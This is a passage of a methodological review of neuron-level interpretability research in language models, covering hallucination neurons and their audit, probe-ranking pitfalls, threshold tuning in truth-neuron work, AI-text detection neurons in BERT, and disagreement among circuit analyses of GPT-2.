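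| k and layer | They searched all layers. They chose the penalty's strength, which sets k, to maximise held-out accuracy plus performance on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed | Results on TriviaQA may be slightly flattering |
| Controls | Equal numbers of random neurons for the classifier, but none beside the compliance results | The evidence that these particular neurons matter is much better for prediction than for compliance |
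| Both effect sizes | Held-out accuracy | There is no replication ratio, but the more useful figure is there |

The classifier's results are good. On TriviaQA, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 84% across the six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers trained on random neurons. Gao and colleagues write that the chosen neurons did better "across all models and evaluation settings", but in their own results on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was 43.1% accurate with the chosen neurons and 50.6% accurate with random ones.

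To test compliance, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. The benchmarks measured how often a model accepted a false premise, followed misleading context, gave up a right answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 adds seven to nine points. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 3 4B, where the tendency to give in to the user rose and then fell.

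Gao and colleagues compare each scaled model with itself at other scaling strengths. Tripling a few random neurons might also make a model less careful, and a matched control would show whether it does. They caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control a model effectively.

### The audit of hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same shape. They used TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (general web questions). They fixed the penalty in advance and found only two to nine neurons in each of the six searches.

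The original labels from Gao and colleagues exclude refusals, but Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect. A question that the model declined to answer ten times would apparently count as a hallucination, so their classifier may partly detect refusals.

They report that detection replicated and exceeded the original figures. Detection did replicate, but the claim that it exceeded the original figures compares two different measures. Their figures are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, minus the 0.5 expected from guessing. The original figures are differences in accuracy between chosen and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, but the numbers match those for Gemma 3 4B.

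Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers, allows a closer comparison. The table shows classifiers trained on TriviaQA for Gemma 3 4B.

| Test questions | Random neurons, Gao and colleagues | Chosen neurons, Gao and colleagues | Chosen neurons, Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 59.7% | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 56.0% | 71.0% | 78.1% |

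The audit replicates the detection claim. It uses different labels and about a quarter as many neurons, and its accuracy is lower than the published accuracy on two datasets and higher on the third.

The audit's main contribution is a protocol of five diagnostics that test whether only the chosen neurons would work. The first three concern a known weakness of the L1 penalty. Suppose two neurons always have the same score. The classifier predicts equally well with a weight of 1 on either neuron or 0.5 on both, and the L1 penalty is 1 in every case. When two neurons are nearly identical, small chance variations in the data therefore determine which one stays on the list. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, and it therefore spreads the weight over similar neurons.

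| Diagnostic in Gemma 3 4B | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons with a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with a neuron not chosen | Above 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between selections on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Chosen neurons that also rank at the top with an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

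All nine results are on the wrong side of the warning levels, though Cavus and colleagues describe these levels as rough guidelines. Two lists of ten neurons with an index of 0.47 share about six, far more than expected by chance. The selection repeatedly picks some of the same neurons, but the named neurons are partly interchangeable with others.

For the first diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues don't report a baseline for how many randomly chosen neurons have a close partner, so 19 of 22 may be typical of the model. In that case, hallucination neurons would not be unusual in having close partners, but the set would still not be unique, because the substitutes would still exist.

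The fourth diagnostic is an intervention. On 500 TriviaQA questions, zeroing nine chosen neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. On BioASQ, zeroing seven chosen neurons in MedGemma lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

Cavus and colleagues call these effects significant "beyond random same-layer baselines", but their significance test compares the zeroed model with the unedited one. On TriviaQA, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than zeroing the random ones, or five questions in 500, and they report no test of that difference. On BioASQ, zeroing the random neurons changed accuracy by twice as much as zeroing the chosen ones, in the opposite direction. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in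 both models, so accuracy did not simply rise or fall with activation.

The intervention also tests a different claim from the original one. Gao and colleagues predicted that suppressing the neurons would make a model less compliant, and they chose the number of neurons partly to keep the model's performance on TriviaQA high. A drop in TriviaQA accuracy is not evidence for or against that prediction.

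For the last diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues compared the neurons chosen on different datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Random lists of these lengths would share fewer than 0.001 neurons on average, so even one shared neuron is notable. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared on both models' BioASQ lists and on Gemma's TriviaQA list. Nobody has yet ablated it alone to see what it does.

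Cavus and colleagues say their results refine the original claim rather than refute it. That is fair for detection, where a few neurons carry a signal that transfers to other questions. The audit narrows the stronger claim that the model keeps that signal in these neurons in particular. The correlations and resampling results also make it hard to maintain Gao and colleagues' claim that their procedure "guarantees that the selection excludes redundant neurons". The audit did not test over-compliance or the origin of the neurons, so claims about those still rest on the original evidence.

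### Ranking and testing with the same classifier

The comparison with random neurons in *H-Neurons* avoids a problem identified in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). That paper showed that when researchers rank neurons with a classifier, often called a probe, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with the top neurons, they mix up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Its "neurons" were the 768 entries of a word's representation in a layer of multilingual BERT, an older Google model, rather than MLP neurons.

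They used two probes that predict grammatical properties, such as tense or gender. One was linear, and the other assumed that the activations follow a normal distribution. They tested each probe with its own ranking of the neurons, the other probe's ranking, and a third based on differences between average activations. They also tested all three rankings in reverse, and a random ranking.

In almost half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the top-ranked neurons gave the best results and the bottom-ranked ones the worst, as expected. In the others, one probe did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its top-ranked ones. Sometimes the probe that assumes normally distributed activations did better because it had memorised the words' labels. In other cases it failed because the activations were not normally distributed.

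The remedy is to keep the probe fixed and change the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the top of a ranking usually beat a random selection, which beat the bottom, so they concluded that all three rankings were informative. With only a few neurons, the linear probe did better using the other probe's ranking than its own. Gao and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on chosen and random neurons, so the gap in performance reflects the neurons.

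Antverg and Belinkov's second warning, that a neuron can carry information the model never uses, does apply to *H-Neurons*. A good probe is therefore not evidence of a causal effect. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, ranking neurons by average activations was not the best method for prediction, but changing its top neurons affected the model's own predictions of the property more than changing the top neurons from either probe.

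### When the selection rule determines the result

Testing on held-out data cannot reveal neurons that the selection rule could not find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) demonstrated this with 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

A researcher looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number, using the text "The number is" followed by each number from 1 to 40. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only those whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number increases. A neuron that is most active around 20 and quiet at both ends has a correlation near zero, so it ranks near the bottom. Testing the top neurons on new numbers would have confirmed this steady pattern, and the researcher would have concluded that the model has no neurons tuned to a middle value.

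Wu and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line to each neuron's activations and found hundreds to thousands of neurons in every model whose activations peaked in the middle. These neurons were common among the 30 best-tuned in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among the 30 best-tuned in Qwen models. Many of these neurons kept a similar pattern when the prompt spelled out the number as a word, so they were not merely detecting particular digits. The exact proportions depend on the threshold for counting a curve as peaked.

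The choice of score also changed a result about languages. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation × gradient on Chinese and English text, then ablated the top neurons for each language. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese more than on English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. From these results alone, they could have concluded that Chinese has its own neurons and English mostly doesn't.

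Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons in nine models by how much more active each neuron was in one language than in the other. The Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine. They describe the asymmetry as flipping, but by these counts it disappears. They do defend the weaker claim that, with the first score, removing a language's neurons hurt that language more than removing the other language's neurons did, in all 17 models.

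Their paper also reports a selectivity score both in and out of sample, which is rare. In one representative model, the individual neurons most selective for a concept separated it from other text by about six standard deviations on the data used to select them and about two on held-out data, a replication ratio of about a third. Several neurons did worse than neurons picked for made-up concepts.

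### Tuning the list until the effect appears

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to find units in MLPs and attention blocks that support true answers over false ones. To reduce selection bias, they chose the neurons on half of their data and ran significance tests on the other half, citing Vul and colleagues. They also corrected for the number of tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 37 neurons lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 62.1%.

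The weakness is in how the paper sets the length of its list of neurons. It starts with a threshold of 20% of the highest score, then adjusts it for each model until there is "a noticeable performance difference" while the model can still follow instructions. The final thresholds range from 1% to 25%. If this search used accuracy on the same questions that supply the final result, the reported drop is partly a product of the search. The paper did no equivalent search for the random neurons.

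Li and colleagues had a sensible reason to tune the threshold, since scores have different scales in different models and a low threshold can remove neurons needed for following instructions. They could have met the same need by fixing the threshold on one half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other. Their tests on other datasets help somewhat, since removing the same 37 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by about eight points on TriviaQA and seven on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But they don't report random controls for those two tests, so the neurons might be important for answering questions of any kind.

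### Neurons that are easy to find and easy to do without

The audit of hallucination neurons found an unstable list. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found a stable list, but ablating those neurons hardly affected the classifier's accuracy on texts from five of the six text generators. On texts from the sixth, Cohere's model, ablating them lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for random neurons.

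For each generator, the lists from 15 training runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with about 0.004 for random lists. These figures slightly overstate stability because the researchers chose the penalty and the sample size to maximise the lowest of these averages, although they did so before analysing any results. The 15 training sets also overlap heavily, with any two from the same five-way split sharing three-quarters of their texts, so lists from separate samples would probably agree less.

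The meaning of "neuron" also needs checking. In this study, the neurons are the 9,216 entries of BERT's hidden states at a special token that stands for the whole text. The interventions change these entries before a separate classifier reads them, and BERT does not run again. The results therefore show which entries matter to that classifier, not which neurons BERT uses to process text.

The researchers defend the neurons' importance in two ways. First, they treat the ablation result as a lower limit on that importance because they regard average activations as unnatural inputs. Second, they replaced the neurons' activations in AI-written texts with values from human ones. This changed the classification of 0.7 to 5.7% of the texts, 7 to 12 times as many as with random neurons, which they take as evidence of partial necessity. But values from a human text add evidence that a person wrote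 the text as well as removing evidence that a machine did. Averaging over both kinds of text removes the evidence without adding much either way, so mean ablation is the better test of necessity. Their description of the neurons as one sufficient set among others fits all of the results.

### Two analysts, one model

A paper can answer all six questions well and still depend on settings that another careful researcher would have chosen differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this dependence for circuits in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would file contradictory ones.

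Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the type of ablation and the metric, using only options from published software. After one method failed to run, 15,840 combinations remained, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Mahale registered the plan before the main run.

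Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour is in a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28%) was that it is in a small circuit in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, they still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes differed 38% of the time, so the agreement was better than chance, but not by much.

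Finding different circuits may not undermine a claim if the circuits are interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues found when they varied the words in the prompt. Mahale tested for this by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

Some of the disagreement comes from circuits that hardly perform the task. A third of the 7,561 circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, compared with 95% for the largest. Few researchers would publish a circuit with accuracy near chance. Within each of the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit led to the same statement, but so did random circuits with 1,000 or more edges, because a circuit that large includes edges in every part of the model.

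Mahale says that the results cover one model and one task, and does not conclude that interpretability evidence is worthless. The results also concern edges, so the 73% does not apply directly to lists of neurons. A reader of a neuron paper can still ask how much its claim depends on the method, since each paper usually reports one combination of score, metric and ablation. Researchers can help answer this by repeating the held-out test with a second metric and a second type of ablation, and reporting all the results.
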